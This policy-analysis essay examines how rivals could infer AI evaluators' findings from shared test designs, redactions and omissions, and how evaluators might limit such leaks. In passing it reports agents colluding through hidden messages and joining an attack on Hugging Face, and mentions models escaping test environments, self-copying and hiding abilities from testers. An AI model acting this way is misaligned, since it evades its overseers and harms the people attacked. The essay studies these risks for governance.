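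A request for a harder test can also be a clue. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that somebody had asked EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI systems, to build a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody had published. Axios didn't name the requester.

The client's request for a harder version is almost no evidence that it had a system that had mastered the existing one (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because almost any serious tester would have wanted something harder that summer. Axios reported that many leading models were scoring highly on routine cyber tests, and that Cisco had built its own benchmark because it had no better way to measure its models.

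A client's payment for the test would have been stronger evidence than its request. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to build the test responsibly, his team would have to buy information about unpublished flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A client that agreed to buy twenty would presumably have a good reason, though it might just have a large budget. Canal also said that one leading AI company had dismissed the problem, telling him that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. If the company meant this seriously, the remark is better evidence about its model than the request is. It is also an ordinary disclosure rather than an inference pieced together from separate details.

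### Time limits, human baselines and attempts

An evaluator also has to decide how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, a system can use in each attempt. AISI sets the limit at 2.5 million for a set of shorter cyber tasks and 100 million for its ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the lower limit is used because it keeps results comparable over time and because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon for them. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time.

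An observer can't tell from a low limit alone whether a system is too strong for the test or the evaluator can't afford longer runs. Someone who guessed from the 2.5 million limit that models were doing too well without it would have been right. But the ARC Prize Foundation stops a system after five times the number of moves a typical person needs, and says it does so because a full test can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

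Token limits can reveal more when an observer compares them across systems. On The Last Ones, AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at most 10 million tokens, and gave newer models up to 100 million. Someone who saw these limits but not the scores could have guessed which models AISI thought worth a long run, though they could have guessed nearly the same from the release dates.

Human baselines, the results of people who attempt the same tasks, are expensive, so evaluators tend to collect them where they expect the comparison to matter. AISI timed experts on over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and estimated the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. This may be because AISI hadn't expected models to reach those tasks so soon, but it is also harder to hire an expert for twelve hours than for one.

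Human time is also an unreliable guide to difficulty for a machine. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks. The same model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, where people can finish most of the games in a few minutes. The analyst with the twelve-page plan knows that each biology task would take an expert two days, or 16 working hours. That is near the upper limit of METR's measurements, but METR tests software skills. Without results from similar biology tasks, the analyst can't tell whether a two-day task is easy or nearly impossible for the systems the institute has seen.

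The number of attempts could help with the headroom problem. If a system succeeds at a task 5% of the time, ten attempts have only a 40% chance of producing at least one success, and an evaluator needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance. An institute that plans 60 attempts at each task may therefore be looking for rare successes. On the two-parameter model with a = 1.5, a 5% success rate puts the system's ability about two units below the task's difficulty, b. Together, the difficulty and the number of attempts therefore suggest an ability near b − 2. This would be a mosaic effect, because the difficulty alone only places the ability between b − 2 and b, and the number of attempts alone reveals nothing about it.

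This works only if the evaluator chose the number of attempts for that reason. AISI gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 ten attempts each at The Last Ones with the full token budget, although one sometimes finished it and the other never did.

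## What do omissions, redactions and revisions reveal?

A missing item can reveal as much as an included one, but only to an observer who knows how the evaluator decides what to leave out. An evaluator may leave out a domain because it found nothing worrying there or because it found something too worrying to mention. Flyorov could interpret the gap in the physics journals because he knew what physicists normally published.

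### The missing chemistry tasks

The twelve-page test plan contains no chemistry tests. The analyst wonders whether the institute has seen an AI system do something dangerous in chemistry, and starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose institutes test whatever worries them and share the whole plan. Institutes with the finding include chemistry 90% of the time, and those without it do so 30% of the time. Chemistry is therefore missing from 10% of the plans of institutes with the finding and 70% of the plans of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 1/7. If a plan omits chemistry, the odds that the institute has the finding fall from 1:9 to 1:63, a probability of about 1.6%.

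Now suppose institutes remove sensitive domains before they share a plan, and chemistry is missing in 60% of cases with the finding and 20% of cases without it. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so the same omission raises the probability of the finding to 25%.

| What the institute does | Likelihood ratio of missing chemistry | Probability of the finding if chemistry is missing | Probability of the finding if chemistry is present |
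|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the whole plan | 1/7 | 1.6% | 25% |
| Removes sensitive domains first | 3 | 25% | 5.3% |

The last column reverses too. If institutes hide what worries them, a chemistry section is mildly reassuring.

An analyst who doesn't know the institute's policy has to average over both possibilities. If the two policies are equally likely regardless of what the institute has found, chemistry is missing in 35% of cases with the finding and 45% of cases without it, so its absence lowers the probability of the finding only to about 8%. If there is a 60% chance that the institute removes sensitive domains, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the absence of chemistry doesn't change the probability.

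Keeping its disclosure policy private therefore gives an institute some protection, but the policy can leak. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a government post on good practice, recommends giving the public, trusted bodies and developers different levels of detail. This is sensible, but anyone who obtains two versions can compare them and see what the evaluator removed.

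Some evaluators explain their omissions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI systems that could automate research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic's evaluations for this threshold cover only AI research. The company's reasons are that AI research probably suits current systems, is easier to assess than the other fields, and could quickly lead to the other dangers. If those are the real reasons, Anthropic would have left out robotics regardless of what it had seen, so the omission is almost no evidence of a finding.

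### When silence counts as bad news

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), an economics paper, models a salesman deciding what to tell a buyer about a product. He has several pieces of data and can withhold any of them, but he can't misreport them, perhaps because the law forbids false claims.

Suppose products have quality scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product scored the average, 50, every seller with a higher score would publish it. Buyers would then realise that the silent sellers all had scores below 50, and would lower their estimate to 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 would then want to publish too, and the process would continue until only the worst seller had no reason to publish. Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom concludes that buyers will assume anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the seller does best to disclose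 everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) reached much the same conclusion.

Milgrom's result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect when the salesman withholds information. A developer that wants to reassure its customers can come close to meeting these conditions. If everyone knows that it ran ten chemistry tests but it publishes only nine results, readers should suspect that the tenth was alarming.

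The argument is weaker for a government institute that shares a test plan with a rival. The institute may also want to hide reassuring results, so the rival can't tell whether withheld results are reassuring or alarming. Publishing is also risky if the details could help somebody build a weapon, and that risk may be the same whether the system passed or failed.

In 1985, the accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed that unraveling also breaks down if the silent party may have nothing to disclose. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a seller in the example never had its product tested. Sellers with scores below about 41 can then stay silent, because the untested products, which average 50, raise buyers' estimate of a silent seller's product to about 41. Even if only 10% of sellers have no test result, sellers with scores below about 24 can stay silent. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*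 extends the problem to senders and receivers who prefer different actions, and finds that doubt about what the sender knows again prevents full disclosure.

Evaluators often have nothing to disclose. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When testers with so little time don't mention chemistry, they may have run out of time to test it. Dye's model fits most shared test plans better than Milgrom's because the observer seldom knows which tests the evaluator ran. An evaluator that publishes its testing schedule loses the protection of this uncertainty, since readers will notice if a result never appears.

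### "Neither confirm nor deny"

In March 1975 several news organisations reported that the Hughes Glomar Explorer, supposedly a company's research ship, really belonged to the US government. It had been built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. Other reports described the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press. The journalist Harriet Phillippi requested the agency's records of those efforts under the Freedom of Information Act. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny the government's involvement, and that even the existence of such records was secret.

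Judge Wright (1976), in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency*, compared this to refusing to show Phillippi a document that read either "yes, we have records" or "no, we do not". People now call the reply a Glomar response and often trace it to this case, but the court didn't uphold it. Wright sent the case back because the CIA should first have explained its refusal publicly, in as much detail as possible. The government had also weakened its position by disclosing papers about the ship in a tax case in Los Angeles. According to a later ruling in *Phillippi v. CIA*, the new Carter administration gave up the refusal and acknowledged the CIA's role in May 1977.

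Refusing to confirm or deny that records exist protects a secret only if the agency also does so when it has nothing to hide. The Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986), guidance for federal agencies, gives the example of ten requests for investigative files on named people. If an agency answers the first nine with "no records" and refuses to confirm or deny the tenth, it reveals that the tenth file exists.

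For its refusals to reveal nothing, an agency that always refuses when it has a file must also refuse whenever it has none. Suppose the requester initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agency has a file. If the agency refuses in half the cases where it has no file, the likelihood ratio is 2 and a refusal raises the probability to 18%. If it refuses in only a tenth of those cases, the ratio is 10 and the probability rises to 53%. If it refuses in all of them, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%.

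In *Bassiouni v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2004), a law professor wanted a list of the CIA's documents about him. Judge Easterbrook gave two reasons for the agency to stay silent even when an answer would be harmless. The official who decides might miss a clue that a foreign intelligence service would catch, and if the agency refused only some requests, each refusal would mark its subject as sensitive. Easterbrook also pointed out that such a list could show what the agency had failed to collect. A list of an institute's tests could likewise show what it had failed to test for.

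Officials could make their refusals more uniform by deciding to refuse before searching for the records. The Office of Government Information Services (2024), which helps people use the Act, explains that an agency ordinarily searches for records before withholding them, and so confirms that they exist. PPSA (2025), a privacy group, complained to the U.S. Supreme Court that the D.C. Circuit had let several agencies refuse without searching, which PPSA argues the Act doesn't permit. Refusing without a search does help secrecy, because an official who hasn't looked can't reveal the answer by hesitating. The Justice Department's 1986 guidance on personal privacy required a search first so that officials could check whether the public interest in the file outweighed the person's privacy.

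An agency can also lose the right to give this reply. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) reports that the CIA couldn't use it for records on drone strikes because it had itself acknowledged having some. In a similar case about the NSA, widespread press reports weren't enough to defeat the refusal. A rival government can still treat a newspaper story as evidence if it finds the story credible.

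For some law-enforcement records, even this reply reveals too much. Congress therefore let agencies treat certain records as if the Act didn't cover them. The Department of Justice tells agencies to include a standard notice about these exclusions in every reply, whether or not they have excluded anything.

If the institute tells its counterpart that it has found nothing alarming in chemistry or cyber operations but can't discuss biology, it makes the mistake in the Justice Department's example. To protect the biology finding, it would have to refuse to discuss all three domains, so it couldn't reassure its counterpart about chemistry and cyber operations.

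### What a redaction leaves visible

A redaction usually reveals more than an unmarked omission because the reader can see where it is. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months and lists what each must cover, including threat models, test results and safeguards. The company promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason, though it warns that many reasons will be very general. Readers can therefore detect withholding, as Milgrom's condition requires, and can often tell roughly what the missing material concerns.

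The reason given for a redaction also affects what a reader can infer from it. Anthropic's policy mentions legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. A trade secret about how the company trained a system would need protection whatever the tests found. A public-safety redaction in the middle of a biology result is more suggestive of a dangerous capability, but the dangerous part may be the test question rather than the system's answer.

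ISED Canada recommends withholding hazardous datasets, lessons from attempts to get around a system's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in the training data of later systems. The training-data risk is the same whether every system fails a test or every system passes it, so readers can infer almost nothing about the result from the missing questions. The post also advises evaluators to analyse what others could infer from the information they share, but this advice concerns inferences about methods of attack, not about findings.

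Developers can also leave a heading visible and withhold everything under it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report released with the model in May 2025, Anthropic explained that a US nuclear agency tests its models for nuclear and radiological risks and that it doesn't publish the results. If Anthropic follows this rule whatever the results show, the gap is equally likely whether they are reassuring or alarming (a likelihood ratio of 1), so readers can't infer anything about the results from it. If Anthropic published one reassuring result, readers would have reason to suspect that the next result it withheld was bad.

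The length of a redaction can help readers work out what was removed. In 2004 the cryptographers David Naccache and Claire Whelan studied a declassified page from a US intelligence briefing of August 2001, with one word blacked out. They identified the typeface, measured the gap and used a computer to find the dictionary words that would fit. The word "an" before the gap ruled out most of the candidates, and they judged "Egyptian" the likeliest of the rest. A redacted number in an evaluation report could be even easier to infer. If a sentence reads "the system passed [gap] of the 20 tasks" and the gap has room for exactly two digits, the system passed at least ten.

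Redactions can also trigger an outside review. Anthropic's policy requires one if a report covers a system that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions prevent public readers from judging the risk. A review could therefore be evidence that a system had crossed the threshold, though the evidence would be weak because Anthropic can commission reviews at other times and the trust that oversees the company can request one. It would probably also be redundant, since each report must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds.

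### Comparing versions

The analyst also has last year's test plan. Suppose its biology tasks took an expert half a day, while those in the new plan take two days. Many innocent causes that could explain either plan alone can't explain this change. If the institute employed the same six biologists in both years, their expertise explains why there is so much biology but not why the tasks became four times as long. The dates of the two plans also show roughly when the institute changed its mind.

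But other innocent causes change over time. On METR's software tasks, the time horizons of leading systems grew roughly sixfold a year between 2023 and 2026. An institute that expected similar progress in biology could have chosen tasks four times as long without seeing any system complete the old ones. Longer biology tasks would be better evidence if the cyber tasks had stayed the same length, because general progress should have affected both.

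A test's disappearance from the plan is also ambiguous. The test may have become saturated, or the evaluator may have found a mistake in it. A similar ambiguity arose on 2 April 2026, when Anthropic updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, and removed the goal of launching a set of ambitious security research projects. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the policy, notes that Anthropic does not treat the roadmap's goals as hard commitments. Without an explanation, someone comparing the two lists might have thought that Anthropic had abandoned the projects. But Anthropic reported that it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

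An observer can date a change more precisely when the evaluator publishes more often. Anthropic took more than nine months to replace version 2.2 of its scaling policy with version 3.0, then issued four more versions in the next four and a half months. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a system it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed. Such an analysis therefore dates the determination to within about a month. If none appears, and Anthropic is following its policy, it made no such determination more than 30 days ago. The observer can infer this because they know the disclosure rule, unlike the analyst looking for chemistry tasks.

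The change to version 3.0 shows how far a stated reason can help readers understand a revision. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic not to train or deploy systems capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. From February 2026, the company separated the plans it would carry out alone from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it couldn't commit to following unilaterally. It explained that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That situation had not yet arisen, but Anthropic thought it likely enough to prepare for.

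An observer might suspect that Anthropic had privately tested a system whose risks it couldn't reduce to the promised level. Anthropic's explanation doesn't rule this out, because a company with such a finding could have given the same one. But if competition was the problem, Anthropic should be willing to promise more when competitors are less of a threat, and the observer can check whether it does. The contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In the July version, that appendix commits Anthropic to delay development if necessary when it has a highly capable system and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This supports the stated reason, but a private finding could still have influenced when Anthropic made the change.

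## How much does a shared design add to what a rival can learn anyway?

An analyst can usually learn more about a rival's findings from other sources than from a shared evaluation design. Developers publish many of their findings, and outsiders can test released systems. A shared design is useful mainly for questions these sources leave open, most of which concern unreleased systems and secret government work.

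### The other ways to find out

The table compares the main channels, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Channel | What a rival can learn | How soon | How reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published findings | Which capability thresholds a developer thinks its system has reached | Usually at release, sometimes weeks earlier | Well, if the rival trusts the developer |
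| Testing a released model | What the model will do for an ordinary user | From the day of release | Well for what it does, poorly for what its safeguards block |
| Testing an open-weight model | Most of what the model can do, with its safeguards removed | From the day the developer publishes the weights | Well, if the rival is good at elicitation |
| Incident reports | Something a system did at least once | Days to months afterwards | Well on what happened, poorly on how often it would happen |
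| Official talks | What the other side's officials worry about | Whenever governments meet | Poorly on details, because officials choose their words |
| Espionage | Possibly the finding itself | Unpredictably | Anything from a stolen report to a rumour |
| A shared design | What the evaluator expected or feared | When the evaluator shares it, possibly before release | Poorly alone, better in combination |

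A rival that can test a system directly can learn far more that way than from a test plan. An American agency can download Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and run any test it likes. Chinese evaluators can't download the leading American models, but some Chinese companies may have seen a great deal of their output. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six companies, including Moonshot AI, of distillation, or copying American models' output. China called the accusation groundless. If it is true, those companies know much more about how the American models behave than they could learn from twelve pages of test headings.

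However, testing a rival's model doesn't reveal how much the rival knows about what the model can do. American testers might discover that a Chinese model gives dangerous help with a laboratory procedure without learning whether anyone in Beijing has noticed. A Chinese test plan with several tasks on that kind of procedure would be a clue that someone had.

Incident reports can be detailed. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by OpenAI's agents that had ended three days earlier. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), public by 26 August, describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joining the attack. A rival probably couldn't have inferred all that from a test plan. But a rival can't learn from one incident, however well described, how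 often the same system would do it again.

Espionage is the hardest channel to assess because its successes stay secret. It can make inference unnecessary, as it had in Moscow before Flyorov wrote to Stalin.

### When the finding is already public

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra would reach the Critical cyber level, the highest in its framework (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic stated which of its chemical and biological thresholds the model had reached.

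Rival governments pay attention to such announcements. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that concern about AI risks rose in both the United States and China after the April release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had cyberattack capabilities beyond anything seen before. Neither government needed Anthropic's test plans to learn about those capabilities.

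The odds calculation shows how little a design adds in such cases. Three choices in the institute's twelve-page plan had a combined likelihood ratio of 15 if they were independent, raising the analyst's probability for the finding from 10% to 62.5%. Suppose instead that the analyst has already read an official announcement of the finding and is 99% sure of it (an invented figure). The same choices would raise the odds from 99:1 to 1,485:1, or the probability to about 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point.

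An analyst who doubts a company's announcement can still learn something from its evaluation design. Suppose a company announces that its system gives experts no useful help with biology, then spends most of its testing budget on tasks for experts. The company might be more concerned than its announcement implies. But the spending could equally be a precaution, so the analyst should become only slightly more suspicious.

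The plan may also be more detailed than the announcement. A threshold such as "Critical" covers many possible skills, and the tasks in the plan could show which ones the company thought worth measuring. For some systems, outsiders publish this detail too. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reported which of its simulated networks GPT-6 Astra could break into.

### Where a design could add more

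If a system is unreleased, a rival mainly gains time from seeing the evaluation design. Suppose an evaluator sees a worrying result in March, writes harder tests in response, and publishes the result when the system comes out in July. A rival who reads the new tests in March gets uncertain evidence of that result four months early. METR measured roughly sixfold yearly growth in the time horizons of leading systems on software tasks. At that rate, time horizons would nearly double in four months, so the head start could be valuable.

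The gap can be shorter, as when OpenAI warned in August of its suspicion about Astra, almost four weeks before release. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported a caution from Xue Lan, who leads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. A company in that position would be writing its tests from guesses, so there may be no finding for a rival to infer.

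A shared design adds more to what a rival can learn when the government's tests are classified, as with the cyber benchmarks that the American executive order of June 2026 called for. If the results stay classified, a rival can't wait for them to appear in a system card. It could still test the same models if they are on sale, but it wouldn't learn which results had alarmed the Americans. But the agencies running the tests may have to show parts of the design to companies or allies, and it could leak from any of them.

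A shared design adds the most to what a rival can learn when the finding behind it comes from intelligence, such as the secret arrest of criminals who used a front company. A rival could not learn about the arrest by testing the AI system. If a task copies unusual details of the case, the criminals' associates could even learn from it that the police know their methods. The risk of exposing such intelligence is probably the strongest reason to examine a design before sharing it.

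### Does secrecy make each shared design more revealing?

A state that publishes almost nothing may reveal more with each design it shares, because its rival has so much left to learn, but only if the rival can interpret the design.

Take the choice to write tasks for a trained biologist, which had a likelihood ratio of 3 in the earlier example. The rival is already 95% sure about an open developer's finding because of its published reports, and the choice raises this to about 98%. For a secretive state, the rival starts at 10%, and the same choice raises this to 25%. The secretive state has given away much more. (All these figures are invented.)

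But a secretive state also hides the reasons for its choices. It may publish no staff pages, job advertisements or earlier test plans, and the rival may think it equally likely that a ministry dictated the choice regardless of any finding. The ratio then falls to about 1.26, and the rival's estimate rises only from 10% to about 12%, a slightly smaller change than for the open developer.

The protection weakens as the state shares more. Once the rival has a second design, it can compare the two and rule out any explanation that applied equally in both years. A secretive state may therefore reveal little with its first design and considerably more with its second or third. Officials who judge the risk by a harmless first exchange could badly underestimate the risk of later ones.

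The United States and China differ in what they keep secret. The leading American companies publish findings about their most capable models but keep the weights private. Several Chinese companies publish their weights, so an American evaluator can measure those models without the Chinese government's help. A Chinese government test plan would add little to such measurements, but it could add more to what Americans know about the government's findings and about unreleased Chinese models.

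### Washington and Beijing start talking again

The two governments discussed an official AI dialogue when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, but few details followed. At an event in San Francisco in July, Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued that talking would serve US national security. Chow reported her saying that Washington can learn through dialogue where China is going with AI and "what are their successes and failures". Without it, she warned, the United States would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

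Chu is unusually frank about why an evaluator might worry. She was discussing diplomacy in general, not test designs, but her remarks would give a Chinese official good reason to check a test plan carefully before handing it over. The same argument applies to what China could learn from US tests. Liu Chong of CICIR, a state think tank in Beijing, has called for US companies to disclose risks. If the companies did so fully, China would have much less need to infer anything from their tests.

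US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York in September. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

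Xi visited Washington later that week. Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the two sides agreed to hold another round of the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

People close to the Chinese negotiators expected the November round of US-China AI talks to start with definitions. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian published by 华尔街见闻, listed three topics. The governments could agree how to grade AI risks, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and bring AI governance into wider exchanges between the two countries. The first topic includes deciding which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control, which comes close to discussing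 testing methods, although those were not a separate item.

Such a definition is a small piece of evaluation design because it works like a capability threshold. If one side proposed to count a model that copies itself to another computer but not one that hides its abilities from testers, the other side might wonder whether the choice reflects what the first side's own models do. But officials who have never seen a test result could also have drafted it that way.

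On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent then told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.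 Neither Bessent's account of the talks nor the Chinese one mentions an exchange of testing methods.

There seems to be no public confirmation that the separate dialogue meeting took place, or that either government has given the other a test design. A Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the meeting's date as 27 November and described preparations for the agenda and the list of participants. Three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. In December, Free Press Journal relayed a South China Morning Post report that the current status of the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the issue in Shenzhen.

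### Why a government might want its rival to know

A leak is most worrying when a rival could use the finding against whoever made it. If a test plan exposes a weakness in a state's defences, a rival gets a chance to exploit it, with no benefit to the state. A competitor that infers a finding could also decide to move faster.

Some findings are different because the danger threatens both sides. Suppose Chinese evaluators have seen a model break out of its test environment, and American evaluators learn this from a shared design. The Americans gain a warning about their own systems, and China loses little unless the design also shows how to make a model do it. Each government would also have more reason to believe that the other takes the danger seriously, because months of expert work on containment tests take much more effort than a speech about AI safety and are therefore more convincing.

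There is some evidence that shared worries could support practical work. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested technical exchanges on evaluating loss of control and on testing systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also asked how to build test environments that contain the models, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). TC260 had included similar concerns in its public framework a few weeks earlier.

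James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was more doubtful at the same event. He didn't think arms control suited AI at this stage, partly because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that negotiators would need. This is a good reason not to expect a treaty soon, but it also supports, perhaps unintentionally, letting each side learn something from the other's tests. If those tests gave each side a better idea of what the other feared, their differences over the risks would at least be easier to measure.

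Knowing a rival's worries might also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not deliberately attacking if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. A government that already knew its rival had been struggling to contain its agents would more readily believe that the intrusion was an accident. But it might also suspect that the rival had prepared this excuse in advance.

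In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, made an early case for sharing what AI systems can and can't do. He argued that this would significantly reduce the risks from powerful AI, even if it also attracted more investment. He wanted people to share tasks and evaluation frameworks as well as results.

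Christiano made this argument when GPT-4 was among the strongest models. OpenAI has since reported a model that reaches the company's highest cyber threshold, so a detailed account of a model's abilities could do more harm today. But the downside he conceded, extra investment, probably matters less now that companies already spend so much. He was also writing about society's general understanding of AI, not about exchanges between rival states, where one side may want to exploit what it learns.

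Even when a government would benefit from its rival knowing a finding, an accidental leak is a poor way to share it. The rival may draw the wrong conclusion, and the government may not know that the rival has inferred anything. A government worried about models escaping from tests can say so directly. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow at the October event, proposed beginning with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including discussions of cases already public. An exchange about the Hugging Face attack, for instance, would let officials compare what had worried each of them without sharing test plans.

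## How can evaluators share methods and reveal less?

Evaluators can reveal less by making the choices they share depend less on what they have found. Most ways of doing this require the evaluator to run tests it doesn't need or give its partners less than they want. Published guidance is of little help here because it is mostly designed to help officials judge one item at a time.

### What current guidance leaves out

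Early guidance from 2023 listed four kinds of hazardous material an evaluator might share: results, test datasets, elicitation techniques, and models deliberately trained to be dangerous. It didn't list threat models, domains or difficulty.

Thurnherr suggests that officials first ask whether sharing an item would be useful. If so, they ask whether it could include a company's proprietary information, and then whether a leak could advance sensitive research or increase national security risks. They share the item by default if both answers are no, and decide case by case if an answer is unclear. Thurnherr treats detailed methods as a grey area mainly because they contain elicitation techniques. A test plan without those techniques would presumably pass, although an analyst could still learn from the choices in it. She recommends splitting her categories into finer ones, which would make each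 answer clearer and give officials smaller pieces that are easier to approve.

Bucknall and colleagues rate the risk that cooperation exposes sensitive information as moderate for evaluations and minimal for shared protocols. They suggest that rivals could cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model tends to produce false or biased content. This suggestion is sensible, but it doesn't help two governments that want to compare their biology tests.

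The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers only automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. In broader advice written for the same network of government institutes, ISED Canada asks evaluators to be as transparent as possible by default and to explain why they developed a test, which risks it addresses and when they created the data. Readers need these facts to judge a result, but an analyst could also use them to rule out innocent explanations for a test's design.

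ISED Canada also recommends that disclosure be proportionate to the system's risk. If an evaluator followed this closely, the length of its report would be a clue to how dangerous it thought the system was. The post's warning about inferences covers only methods of attack, but evaluators could extend it to findings.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes that developers report early signs of a dangerous capability to government institutes before release, and that the institutes exchange those reports. It divides the path towards an unacceptable risk into zones, with tighter security in each successive zone and classification if necessary. This may suit allies who are entitled to read the findings and so don't need to infer them. But an outsider who noticed that an institute had started classifying its biology reports would have reason to suspect that the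 findings were becoming more serious.

None of this guidance requires a check on what several shared items reveal together. The twelve-page test plan shows why that matters. Suppose the institute's rule is to release any item that leaves an observer's probability for the finding below 30%. The observer starts at 10%, and the choices are independent. (These are the invented numbers from the earlier example.)

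| Item in the plan | Probability from this item alone | Probability from this item and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| Most task groups concern biology | 18% | 18% |
| Tasks assume a trained biologist | 25% | 40% |
| Each task takes an expert two days | 22% | 62.5% |

An official who checks each item separately sees only the middle column and approves all three.

### Keeping one record

The institute could instead keep a record of everything it has disclosed. For each item, an official would note the date, the recipient, the finding it might point to, the estimated likelihood ratio, and any cause it shares with earlier items. Before each release, a reviewer would estimate what all the items together suggest. With a 30% limit, the reviewer would approve the focus on biology but not the mention of a trained biologist. The authors could then replace "trained biologist" with something vaguer,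 or release that detail instead of the focus on biology if it would be more useful to the partner.

The institute should keep one record of everything it shares, whoever receives it, because a rival may obtain what it gave an ally. The record should also include job advertisements and ministers' speeches. The institute doesn't control the speeches, but it can take them into account once they are public.

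The reviewer must apply the same limit whether or not the institute has the finding. Otherwise, a refusal would suggest that the institute has it, just as "neither confirm nor deny" would give an agency away if it said this only about files it has. The institute must therefore list the questions a rival might ask and protect the answers to all of them, including many that are harmless, which takes a lot of staff time.

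The likelihood ratios would also be guesses, though the institute could check them by testing the accumulated file on people who haven't seen the results. The file would need strong protection, because a spy who stole it would get the pieces already collected and sorted, along with the institute's notes on what each one means.

### A fixed menu of domains

The institute can use a record to judge what its choices reveal, and it can make those choices less revealing by committing to a fixed menu of domains. It decides in advance which domains it will test over the next three years and tests them regardless of what it finds.

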